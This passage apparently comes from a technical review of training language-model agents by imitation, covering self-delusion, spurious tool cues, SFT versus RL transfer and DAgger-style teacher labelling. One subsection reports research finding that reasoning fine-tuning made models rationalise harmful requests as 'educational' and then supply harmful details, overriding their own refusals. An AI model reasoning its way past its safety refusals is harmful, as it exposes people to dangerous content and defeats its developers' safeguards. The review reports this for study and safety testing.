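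More demonstrations do not help when the teacher acts on information the learner cannot see. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that a learner trained with forward KL can at best match the average of the teacher's behaviour over everything the teacher might have known. The hidden information can make a large difference. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model had started a solution badly, a teacher with the reference answer recovered in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the learner.

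*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) studied a model learning to answer questions about images from a teacher, which was a copy of the model that saw only the relevant part of each image. The evidence took up a median of 68% of the teacher's image tokens but 1.1% of the learner's, and the closer view alone raised accuracy from 50.6% to 77.2%. The teacher did not have to search for the evidence, so its answers never showed the learner when or where to look more closely. After training, the learner called its tools less often.

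Confident demonstrations can also make a model less likely to check its own reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) asked five models to solve problems without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each one on 800 of its own correct solutions. All five got worse on a competition maths exam. The strongest model's score fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and it corrected itself less often. These results are compared with the models before fine-tuning, so some of the drop may come from fine-tuning itself rather than the confident style. A filter that checks only answers would have kept all the training solutions, because they were all correct.

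### When an agent's own actions become evidence

A hidden cause creates another problem once the learner starts acting. In the demonstrations, the teacher's earlier actions are good evidence of what the teacher knew. For example, if the teacher edited file A, the bug was in file A. When the learner acts, the earlier actions are its own guesses, but SFT has trained it to treat them as an informed teacher's actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this *self-delusion*.

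One of their examples has five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The learner doesn't know, and happens to pull lever 3, which pays nothing. The table gives the probability that lever 3 is the best, calculated in two ways:

| | Own pull counted as the teacher's | Own pull counted as a guess |
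|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing lever 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After it pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

The right-hand column shows the correct calculation. In the left-hand column, a failure makes lever 3 look better. Choosing lever 3 multiplies the odds that it is the best by six, and the failure only divides them by three, so each failed pull doubles the odds. After three failures in a row, the probability is 67%. In one of Ortega and colleagues' sampled runs, a learner of this kind pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 turns, although lever 1 was the best, and won five times.

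Statisticians call the action in the right-hand column an *intervention*. The agent can learn from the action's effects, but not from the fact that it chose that action. To train an agent to do this, Ortega and colleagues let the learner act, ask the informed teacher what it would have done at that point, and apply log loss to the teacher's answer. The learner's action stays in the history, so the actions there no longer reveal what the teacher knows.

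The procedure resembles DAgger, but the reason for it is different. DAgger helps less as the learner copies the teacher more accurately, whereas self-delusion persists however large the network and the dataset are. Ortega and colleagues also show that recorded demonstrations alone are not enough in general, because they don't show what the teacher would have done after an action it didn't take. The problem is small when observations quickly reveal the hidden fact, as a clear error message often does.

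This kind of teaching would only partly fix the agent that guesses between two files. After a wrong edit to A and a failed test, the teacher would say to edit B, and the learner would learn to switch. But the teacher still never opens the log, so the learner would not learn to read it first. *RAIL* (2026) reports that DAgger with a better-informed teacher reduces distribution shift, but the teacher still has information the learner lacks. Its method trains the teacher to rely on what the learner can also see, and in two test environments the learner matched the teacher.

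### Wrong cues in language-model agents

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a model on 500 factual questions, which usually need a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually need Python. They added a meaningless tag that looked like a label from a web index to every factual question. They then tested the model on school maths problems with and without the tag. It searched the web in 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% of those without, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. For a model trained without the tag, the difference was 1.4 points.

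Accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), because the model could ignore the search results and still answer correctly. A test that scored only answers would not have revealed the fault. Yang and colleagues trained with RL, so learning from rewards does not prevent this kind of error. Attaching programming-related tags to the maths problems had little effect. The model had not improved at maths during training, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a model associates a cue with a tool only after it has learned to use the tool well.

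Language-model agents also repeat themselves. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave six models, each with under two billion parameters, a history containing a failed tool call and its error message. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement still produced 83% of the effect, so most of it came from the presence of the call in the history. This is consistent with self-delusion, but Gumaan favours the simpler explanation that language models tend to copy text in their context.

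In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. Qwen3-8B repeated its latest completed call in 3.3% of samples when the history included that call, and in 48.8% when they removed it. But Gumaan inserted mistakes that the models were unlikely to make, while Chen and colleagues used calls that the model had chosen itself. Removing such a call recreates the situation in which the model chose it, so the model often chooses it again. Gumaan also found that deleting failed attempts multiplied exact repeats by 2.6.

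Qwen3-8B repeated a call and got the same result at least once in 29.0% of tasks, even when it had its full history. SFT can make this repetition worse. Lauffer and colleagues found that some trajectories passed every test but contained long loops, and that training on them severely damaged the model. They now discard any trajectory with the same action three times in a row or with 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

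### Remedies

The simplest check, used by Yang and colleagues, is to change a suspected cue, leave everything else the same, and measure how often the agent's action changes. If the cue should not matter but does, developers can vary it in the training data, for instance by putting the tag on half of the questions of each kind, so that the tag no longer predicts the tool. This works only for cues that someone has thought of.

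Developers can also hide the cue, as with the covered dashboard. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* for a small module that learns from a person's interventions to correct a large robot model. If the large model proposes moving 10 cm and the person moves 12 cm, the module should learn to add 2 cm. But if the module receives the proposal as input, it can instead learn the whole 12 cm movement from the images and subtract 10, which is much harder and makes no use of what the large model has learned. With the proposal hidden and two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug rose from 10.0% to 53.3%. Guo and colleagues argue that no amount of data would remove the shortcut. However, their proof shows that the shortcut is equivalent to behaviour cloning, so it should work well with enough interventions, though a few hours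 of corrections are not enough.

Hiding parts of the agent's history can also remove useful information. When Chen and colleagues summarised the history to save space, the share of tasks with loops rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. For failed calls, Gumaan got better results by replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong, which removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help.

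If nobody knows which input is misleading, developers can intervene to find out. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and used the total reward to estimate which inputs helped. In MountainCar and Hopper, this found the true causes within tens of attempts. The method needs a reward and a setting where failure is safe, and it works less well when each input mixes several features. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that varies only the starting situation and needs neither a reward nor further help from the teacher, but tests it on only two simple control tasks.

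Spencer and colleagues propose changing the weight of each demonstration without changing the inputs. If the learner spends 10% of its time in a simulator in a kind of state that makes up 1% of the demonstrations, the examples of that state get ten times the weight. This doesn't work for states the teacher never visited, because there are no examples of them to reweight.

Developers have to ask the teacher about those states, which can take many questions. De Haan and colleagues found that, with the misleading cue present, DAgger needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. If the teacher can see something the learner can't, its answers will have the same fault as its demonstrations. In that case, developers should first limit the teacher to the learner's inputs or have it demonstrate how to find the missing information.

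## Whether example-trained agents transfer worse than reward-trained ones

Many researchers expect agents trained with RL to cope better than agents trained on examples when something changes after training. The best-known evidence is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title has become a common summary of how the two methods differ. Later experiments have cast doubt on both claims in the title. SFT can transfer well when its data and training schedule are good, and agents trained with RL can do badly in environments they have never seen.

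### New card values and new action names

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It turns by naming a compass direction, such as "east", during training and a relative direction, such as "slightly left", in the test. The prompt always states the rule that applies. Each task has a text version and a version with images.

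Both methods started from the same SFT model, because the original model gave long, unstructured answers that the reward function could not score. The experimenters then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. Under the new rules, the results were:

| Task | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
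| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures measure solved hands, but the navigation figures measure correct single steps. If errors were independent, an agent with 91.8% accuracy per step would complete only about 43% of ten-step routes. In the image version of navigation, neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the new rule. The drop after SFT was much larger than the improvement after RL, which was only about three points in the card game.

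Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, where SFT lowered success from 23.6% to 13.7% and RL raised it to 41.2%. They also trained it on routes in New York and tested it in nine cities around the world, where SFT lowered success from 16.7% to 11.1% and RL raised it to 77.8%. The second test had only 18 routes, so the drop after SFT is a single route and may not be meaningful. The gain after RL, from three routes to fourteen, is too large to dismiss.

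The card game set-up favoured RL in one respect, because the RL model practised with up to five tries per hand and feedback after each, as in the test, while the SFT examples paired one prompt with one correct answer. More tries helped RL, which improved success under the new card rule by 0.5 points with one try per hand and by 6.0 points with ten. To check whether the SFT data were at fault, Chu and colleagues added mistakes and feedback to the card examples, but SFT still lowered the score under the new rule. They concluded that the problem lies in SFT itself. However, these examples still came from a game with one fixed rule, so the experiment did not test the effect of training on more varied rules.

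The paper's sample prompt for the new card rule also contradicts itself, giving the new values in the task description but the old ones in the answer-format instructions. If the tests used that wording, it would have made models more likely to keep applying the old rule, although the prompt was the same for both methods.

### A prompt that never changes

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. During training, the moves were always called up, down, left and right, but in one test the prompt renamed them 1, 2, 3 and 4. After SFT on correct moves alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary puzzles and none of those with renamed moves.

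To find out why, they built a "fake" version of the test, in which the prompt specified numbers but the game accepted only the original words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play but was ignoring the instruction about what to call the moves. Since that instruction had been identical in every training example, ignoring it never increased the log loss. The models followed new instructions early in training but lost this ability as training continued.

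On larger grids that never appeared in training, the same SFT model solved 64% of one-box puzzles, compared with 34% for a model trained with RL. "Memorises" is therefore misleading, because the model had learned something general about Sokoban as well as learning to ignore part of the prompt.

The remedy was to give the moves new random names in every example and state them in the prompt. For the card game, the team varied the values of the face cards. Separately, they tried demonstrations that included written reasoning. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, where "harder puzzles" have a larger grid and two boxes:

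| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed | Sokoban, harder puzzles | Cards, faces worth 5 | Cards, faces worth 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0% | 19% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT with reasoning | 80% | 28% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 98% | 40% | 93% | 89% |
| RL | 69% | 10% | 80% | 80% |

The last column uses the same card values as Chu and colleagues' test, and varied prompts alone made almost no difference there. In that test, the model has to both notice the new rule and calculate with numbers above 10, which no training hand contained. Varied prompts solved the first problem, as the column for faces worth 5 shows, but only written reasoning solved the second. The fixed prompt better explains the collapse in navigation, where mainly the names of the actions changed, though Lin, Sang and colleagues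 did not test that task.

Their SFT models also benefited from RL, because the written reasoning they learned from came from a Qwen3-8B model that had already trained on each task with RL. The team kept only that model's correct answers. For each model, they reported the version with the highest average score on these same tests, which inflates the results. Some of the RL runs were also weak. The Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles. On hands of five cards, where its RL run went better, Llama scored 37% after RL and 23% after the best SFT recipe.

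### Stopping too early

Stopping training too early can also make SFT look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with no earlier fine-tuning, on 20,480 maths problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote long reasoning and a solution for each, and the team kept only correct solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths, but its scores in other subjects had improved only a little or fallen, so a team that stopped there would conclude that SFT does not transfer.

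Ren and colleagues continued training for eight passes. On several tests of coding, science and following instructions, scores dropped, then recovered and rose above their starting level. The model's answers grew longer as scores fell, and when scores were lowest, it wrote very long answers that kept exploring unproductive paths. Later its answers became shorter and more accurate. One interpretation is that the model first copied the length of the teacher's reasoning, and only later what made it work.

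A second experiment isolated the effect of repetition by keeping the number of updates at 640 in all three runs below. AIME24 is a competition maths exam, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Examples | Examples per update | Passes | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
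| About 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| About 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| About 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |

The last two runs processed the same total number of examples, so they needed about the same computation. Training on 2,500 problems eight times worked better than training on 20,000 problems once. The first run did best, but it processed eight times as many examples as either of the others.

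More training does not always help. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and made 16 passes over the data, scores fell broadly, including in maths. In Lin, Sang and colleagues' experiment, the answer-only models got steadily worse at following new instructions over up to 15 passes and did not recover. So longer training seems to help when the demonstrations contain reasoning worth learning, but it cannot compensate for a prompt that never changes.

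### Solution quality and the base model

Ren and colleagues also varied the training data. One set removed the long reasoning from the original examples and kept the final worked solution. Another paired the same problems with solutions written by people, which were often short and sometimes skipped steps. The last came from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, with long reasoning by Qwen3-32B. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

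| Test | Before SFT | Long reasoning | Solution only | Human-written solutions | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 77.8% | 95.1% | 82.4% | 74.8% | 91.5% |
| AIME24 (maths) | 14.7% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 14.0% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 37.5% | 55.1% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 43.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 44.1% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 38.4% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8% | 74.4% | 69.1% | 59.0% | 65.4% |
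| IFEval (instructions) | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 52.8% | 61.3% |
| AlpacaEval (answer quality, score) | 0.53 | 1.42 | 2.11 | −0.45 | 1.36 |
| HaluEval (truthfulness) | 54.7% | 72.8% | 70.9% | 62.7% | 72.3% |
| TruthfulQA (helpfulness) | 94.4% | 95.6% | 100% | 88.6% | 92.4% |

Training on the human-written solutions lowered eight of the nine scores, including both maths scores, even though the problems were the same as in the two columns to the left. Earlier studies of how SFT transfers often used this kind of data. A researcher who tested only this set could easily blame SFT for a drop caused by poor solutions.

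The Countdown column is the most surprising. Training on the game nearly tripled the AIME24 score and improved coding and science, even though the game teaches almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. The habit of trying something, checking it and going back when it fails apparently transferred to the other tasks. However, the model got slightly worse at following instructions.

The base model has to be capable enough to benefit. Given the same maths data and training schedule, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion-parameter models improved less, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, even in maths. The smallest model also kept writing long answers, as if it had never got past the first stage of copying. Size alone does not determine the benefit, since training on Countdown raised the MATH500 score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger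 but weaker model, by less than one point.

The quality of examples affects transfer in agents too. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) compared SFT on successful and failed attempts at scientific software tasks, using the same teacher and number of training tokens. Training on successful attempts raised the scores of two 27-billion-parameter models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a different set of command-line tasks, by 5.6 and 6.0 points. Training on failed attempts lowered the score slightly, from 47.9% to 46.8%.

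### Safety got worse as reasoning improved

The same training that improved reasoning also made models more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested three models on HEx-PHI, a collection of such requests. After SFT on maths problems with long reasoning, all three complied substantially more often. The increase was much smaller when the training examples contained the same solutions without the long reasoning, so the maths itself was not the main cause.

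Before training, the models often refused briefly. Afterwards they tended to begin with a warning, reason that the answer might serve "educational purposes", and then provide harmful details. Simple text-matching rules found such self-justification in 67.3% of responses after training with long reasoning, 31.0% after training without it, and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues hypothesize that the models had learned to persist until they got past any obstacle, and treated their own refusal as another obstacle. This explanation fits the difference between the two training sets well.

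This agent learned persistence from maths problems and then kept going where its developers would want it to stop, so improvement on unfamiliar tests is not enough to show that an agent has transferred the right things. Teams that fine-tune on long reasoning should repeat their safety tests afterwards, even if their demonstrations contain nothing harmful.

### Giving both methods the same amount of data

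RL usually learns from many more solutions than SFT does. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an RL run that generated eight solutions to each maths problem with SFT runs that, at first, trained on only one. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on 12 kinds of task outside maths from 33.8 to 43.8 out of 100. SFT on one correct solution per problem improved maths about as much as RL did but transferred less well.

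Hou and colleagues then changed the amount of SFT data in stages:

- They kept only the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had managed to solve during RL. Transfer improved, even though this set was smaller. One possible reason, they suggest, is that training on problems the model could not solve during RL harms transfer.
- They matched the number of correct solutions that RL had produced, about 39,000. Transfer came close to that of RL.
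- They added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to match the total number of RL attempts. SFT now transferred about as well as RL.

At this size, a mixture of 90% solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B transferred better than RL did.

Surprisingly, wrong solutions helped here, even though failed attempts did not help the terminal agents. Hou and colleagues point out that a solution with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps. They also added their wrong solutions to 39,000 correct ones, while the terminal models trained only on failures.

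Hou and colleagues think the larger sets helped because they included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. A language model identified 138 methods in the solutions, most of them uncommon, and models trained on more solutions used the rare methods more often on new tasks. The researchers also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that RL learns every correct method about equally because each earns the same reward, whereas SFT reliably learns only the methods that are common enough in its data. In the earlier experiment with handwritten digits, SFT similarly copied one arbitrary choice among several correct answers.

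Two details weaken the case for SFT. Most of the data in the best mixture came from a model that had already gone through RL, so the experiment shows that SFT can copy behaviour that transfers, but not that a team could have skipped RL. Part of the gap in the first runs may also have come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the RL model scored 45.7%, while several SFT models scored around 1%. Random guessing would score higher, which suggests that the scoring software often failed to find an answer in what the SFT models wrote.

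Ren and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen3-14B, using the same problems and number of updates for SFT and RL. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. But the SFT examples came from a stronger model, the two runs used different amounts of computation, and RL results depend heavily on reward design. Ren and colleagues decline to conclude that SFT is generally better.

### Agents trained with RL in unfamiliar environments

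If RL reliably taught general skills, an agent trained in one environment should improve in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, using five text environments: online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting objects in a Minecraft-like game (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and moving through a grid (BabyAI). They divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard by how often the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded before training.

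The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B. The second and third columns cover only hard tasks, before training and after RL on easy tasks. The other columns cover all tasks, and the last one gives the average and range for agents trained in one of the other four environments.

| Environment | Hard tasks, before | Hard tasks, after RL on easy ones | All tasks, before | All tasks, after RL here | All tasks, after RL elsewhere |
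|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 28.6 | 86.5 | 32.5 (10.3 to 47.1) |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 31.1 (29.4 to 33.3) |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 33.6 | 80.9 | 37.8 (35.3 to 40.8) |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 92.0 | 25.1 (16.8 to 31.5) |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 67.0 | 88.8 | 77.6 (72.9 to 80.3) |

Training on easy tasks helped a great deal with hard tasks in the same environment, but training in a different environment helped little. RL raised scores by an average of 41 points in environments where the agent had trained and 3.4 points elsewhere. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, gaining an average of 3.3 points in unfamiliar environments.

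The averages hide large effects in both directions. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, because the agent had learned to search for key details rather than paste the whole request into the search box. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every turn, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list and chose invalid actions in environments without one. This resembles the Sokoban failure after SFT, in that both agents adapted to something that never changed during training and failed when it changed. ALFWorld was especially hard to transfer to. It answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which gives an agent new to it no hint of what to try instead.

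The conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), describes transfer to unseen environments as "unstable", while the earlier version called it "weaker". "Unstable" is a fair description, since scores rise by 18 points in one case and fall by 18 in another.

These results do not show that SFT would have done better, because the main experiments include no SFT agents. The closest evidence comes from the ALFWorld agents in the section on testing, which trained by SFT on three kinds of task and did far worse on the other three. But the two sets of results are not comparable, because Xi and colleagues separated tasks by difficulty, and a change in difficulty may be easier to handle than a new kind of task.

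### Two recent results that favour RL

SFT still transfers badly in some 2026 experiments. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour. In one comparison, the training questions were all about how likely a certain change to a prompt was to alter the model's answer. The test included other kinds of question, such as what the model would write in full or which edit would change its answer. A score of zero means the model did no better than a simple rule based only on the model's average behaviour.

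| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.007 | +0.108 |
| SFT | −0.069 | −0.019 |
| SFT, then RL | −0.110 | +0.104 |
| RL | +0.070 | +0.129 |

Both models got worse after SFT and better after RL. Zeng and colleagues read the Llama model's answers to unfamiliar kinds of question and found that much of the drop in its score after SFT came from gibberish, which scored zero. They think SFT had fitted the model so closely to one form of answer that it could no longer produce others. For Qwen3-8B, they tried six ways of writing the training answers, and all six lowered its overall score.

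Narrow training data does not seem to fully explain this effect. Every SFT example asked the same kind of question, as in the fixed-prompt problem, but the RL run was just as narrow and did not have this effect. Broader data also did not fully solve the problem in a related test, where the model had to predict its own output. Qwen3-8B scored −0.024 after SFT on examples from varied sources, which was far above the −0.377 of a model another team had trained on narrower data, but still below zero. RL on that task produced a positive score.

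Fu and Liu (2026) found a smaller advantage for RL in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. They tested whether models can combine familiar parts in new ways, for example by carrying out "jump twice and turn left" after seeing each half only in other commands. RL with a simple right-or-wrong reward beat SFT on all four benchmarks with both models, usually by one to four points. The largest gain was on commands longer than those in training, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 11.9% with SFT and 18.5% with RL.

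When Fu and Liu drew many answers from each model and counted a problem as solved if any was correct, most of the difference between the SFT and RL models disappeared. The SFT model could already produce the right answer, and RL mainly made the model more likely to give it on the first try. The RL models also began with an SFT stage, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.

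### Why the experiments disagree

How well SFT transferred was most clearly related to how varied the demonstrations were. SFT did badly when every example used the same instructions, the same form of answer or a bare answer with no reasoning. It matched or beat RL when the examples varied the instructions, included sound reasoning or showed many solutions to each problem. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise suggests that poor transfer may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than from an inherent weakness of SFT. That is right about most of the failures here, but RL transferred better under the same narrow conditions in experiments by Chu and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, which is an advantage for a team that cannot vary its data.

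A likely reason is that log loss keeps raising the probability of the demonstrated tokens even after the model solves the task every time, so an irrelevant habit can continue to strengthen. GRPO makes no update when all of the model's attempts at a task succeed. RL also trains on answers the model already gives, so it tends to change the model less. Lin, Sang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by adding a penalty to SFT for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty made the model better at following new instructions, but varying the prompts helped more, so drift from the starting model is probably only part of the cause.

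In all three replies that defend SFT, the best examples came largely from models that had been trained with RL. The replies are good evidence that log loss does not prevent transfer, but weak evidence that RL is unnecessary, because someone first had to train those models with RL. A team that can already use such a model as its teacher can benefit without repeating that training, but one that relies on human demonstrations, which seldom include complete reasoning, may not get the same results.

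For agents, the largest gap in the evidence is on transfer to wholly new environments. Varied prompts help with renamed actions, and written reasoning helps with harder problems, but neither experiment tested a wholly new environment, which is where Xi and colleagues found that RL added least. Most of the direct comparisons use short puzzles or exam questions and models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. None of them compares SFT and RL on long tasks in unfamiliar environments, so the data don't show whether either method produces agents that transfer better there.

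A team can test its own agent more directly by renaming the tools, changing the order of their arguments, stating the changes in the prompt, and comparing success before and after training. If the trained agent fails, the team can run the fake version of the test, which still accepts the old names even though the prompt gives new ones. If the agent succeeds there, it still has the skill but is ignoring the instructions, so a sensible first fix is to add demonstrations with varied names. If it fails there too, the problem lies elsewhere, and varying the names probably won't be enough.

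## Collecting the teacher's labels where the learner goes

Varied demonstrations prepare an agent for changes that someone thought to include. They rarely show it how to recover from its own mistakes, because a competent teacher seldom makes the same ones. To collect examples of recovery, developers can run the agent, see what situations it reaches, and ask the teacher what to do in them.

### DAgger, round by round

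Ross and colleagues designed DAgger for this purpose. It works in rounds:

1. The teacher does the task, and developers train a first learner on its demonstrations.
2. The learner does the task. In early rounds, the teacher can take a random share of the steps, because a weak learner may otherwise spend whole attempts in states that a better one would never reach.
3. For every state reached, the teacher gives the action it would take there, even if the learner is the one acting.
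4. Developers add these state-action pairs to those from all earlier rounds and train a new learner on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the learner that does best in validation.

Suppose the first round produced ten demonstrations of 20 turns each, or 200 pairs, and the learner now attempts the yamllint bug alone. With invented details, the second round might begin like this:

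| What the learner has in front of it | What the learner does | What the teacher would do |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report | Searches the code for "ignore" | Searches the code for "ignore" |
| Search results listing `cli.py` and `config.py` | Opens `cli.py` | Opens `config.py` |
| The text of `cli.py`, which does not contain the fault | Opens `cli.py` again | Opens `config.py` |
| The same text twice | Opens `cli.py` a third time | Opens `config.py` |

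The environment carries out the actions in the middle column, and the next learner trains on those in the right-hand column. The last two states are not in the original 200 pairs because the teacher always went straight to `config.py`.

Suppose the learner opens the wrong file in 20% of attempts and never recovers. Fifty labelled attempts would include about ten of these. If each continues for 18 turns after the mistake, they add about 180 examples of what to do after opening the wrong file. If the retrained learner still opens the wrong file just as often but recovers nine times out of ten, failures from this cause fall from 20% of attempts to 2%. The next round shows what the new learner gets wrong.

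Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A learner trained only on a person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. When the learner trained with DAgger, driving one lap per round, it almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A learner trained on its demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, where it had no examples to copy. DAgger supplied labels for those positions, and the learner was then able to get free.

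### The linear guarantee

If a learner disagrees with the teacher at a fraction ε of the *teacher's* states, the classical bound on its loss over T steps is εT². Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger can produce a learner with

extra cost ≤ μ · T · ε + a constant

Here μ is recoverability, the most harm one wrong action can do if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. ε is now the error rate, on the states the learners themselves reached, of the single policy that best fits the labels from all rounds.

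The main step of the proof compares attempts in which the learner acts first and hands over to the teacher at different steps. Moving the handover one step later changes one action. If the learner would have chosen the teacher's action, the expected cost stays the same, and otherwise it rises by at most μ. After T such moves the learner acts alone, so the total extra cost is at most μ multiplied by Tε, the expected number of disagreements. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and a μ of ten steps, the first term of the bound is one step, compared with ten under the classical bound.

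The guarantee has several conditions:

- *Mistakes must be recoverable.* If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, μ is about as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.
- *One policy must fit all the labels.* This is harder than fitting the teacher's demonstrations, since the learner's states include some very odd ones.
- *The loss must be strongly convex,* which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. This was true of the simple linear controller in the racing game, but it is not true of neural networks.
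- *There must be enough rounds.* Even with unlimited data in each round, their number has to grow roughly in proportion to μT. The teacher's share of the steps also has to shrink towards zero.

The guarantee covers the best learner from all the rounds, which may not be the last one. It is therefore a reason to expect DAgger to help a language-model agent, but it doesn't ensure that it will.

### Human teachers and takeovers

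Labelling actions for DAgger is unnatural for a person. The kart controller chose a steering angle five times a second, and each lap gave about 1,000 examples, so 15 rounds required roughly 15,000 labels, or 50 minutes of steering. In all but the first round, the person had to provide these labels while the learner drove. Drivers normally adjust their steering after seeing its effect, but a person labelling the learner's driving sees no effect and can easily turn too far or too late without noticing. With a real vehicle, the person would also have to let the learner continue towards a crash while recording the right response.

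A person labelling commands has less time pressure, but must read the previous 29 turns to give the right command at turn 30. The teacher for language-model agents is therefore usually another model.

A robot operator can avoid both problems by watching the robot work, taking control when it starts to go wrong, steering it back to a good position, and returning control. The operator's movements become new demonstrations that begin in states the robot itself reached. The plug-insertion module described in the section on wrong cues learned from such interventions.

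Takeovers provide less information than full DAgger labels, because they contain the right action only for the steps the operator controlled. If the robot receives 20 commands a second and the operator takes half a second to react, about ten bad commands come before each correction. Developers should exclude these from training, or the robot will learn the mistake along with the recovery. An operator who always waits until the gripper has missed the cup teaches the robot how to try again, but not how to aim better the first time.

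Corrections are also a small part of the data, so developers may need to repeat them or give them more weight. If ten minutes of corrections are added to ten hours of demonstrations, they make up 1.6% of the examples. Long stretches without a takeover are weak evidence that the robot was doing well, since the operator may have been inattentive or tolerated a clumsy movement.

### Handing a coding task to the teacher halfway

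Lauffer and colleagues used a similar handover for coding agents, as in the yamllint run. The learner started each task, and the teacher took over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finished it. The software rewrote the history in the teacher's usual format, with no mention that another model had produced it.

With DAgger, developers can't test whether an action the teacher suggests would have worked when nobody carries it out. In this arrangement, the teacher finishes the task, so developers can run the project's tests and discard the runs that fail. The learner alone solved 36% of the training tasks, while runs that the teacher finished succeeded 62.3% of the time.

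Their larger learner, with 32 billion parameters, had already trained on 2,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's demonstrations. The table shows what further training did to its score on SWE-bench Verified:

| Further training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 plain demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 handover runs and 961 plain demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 handover runs and 2,000 plain demonstrations | 40.0% |
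| Handover runs without the filter for repetitive runs | 36.4% |
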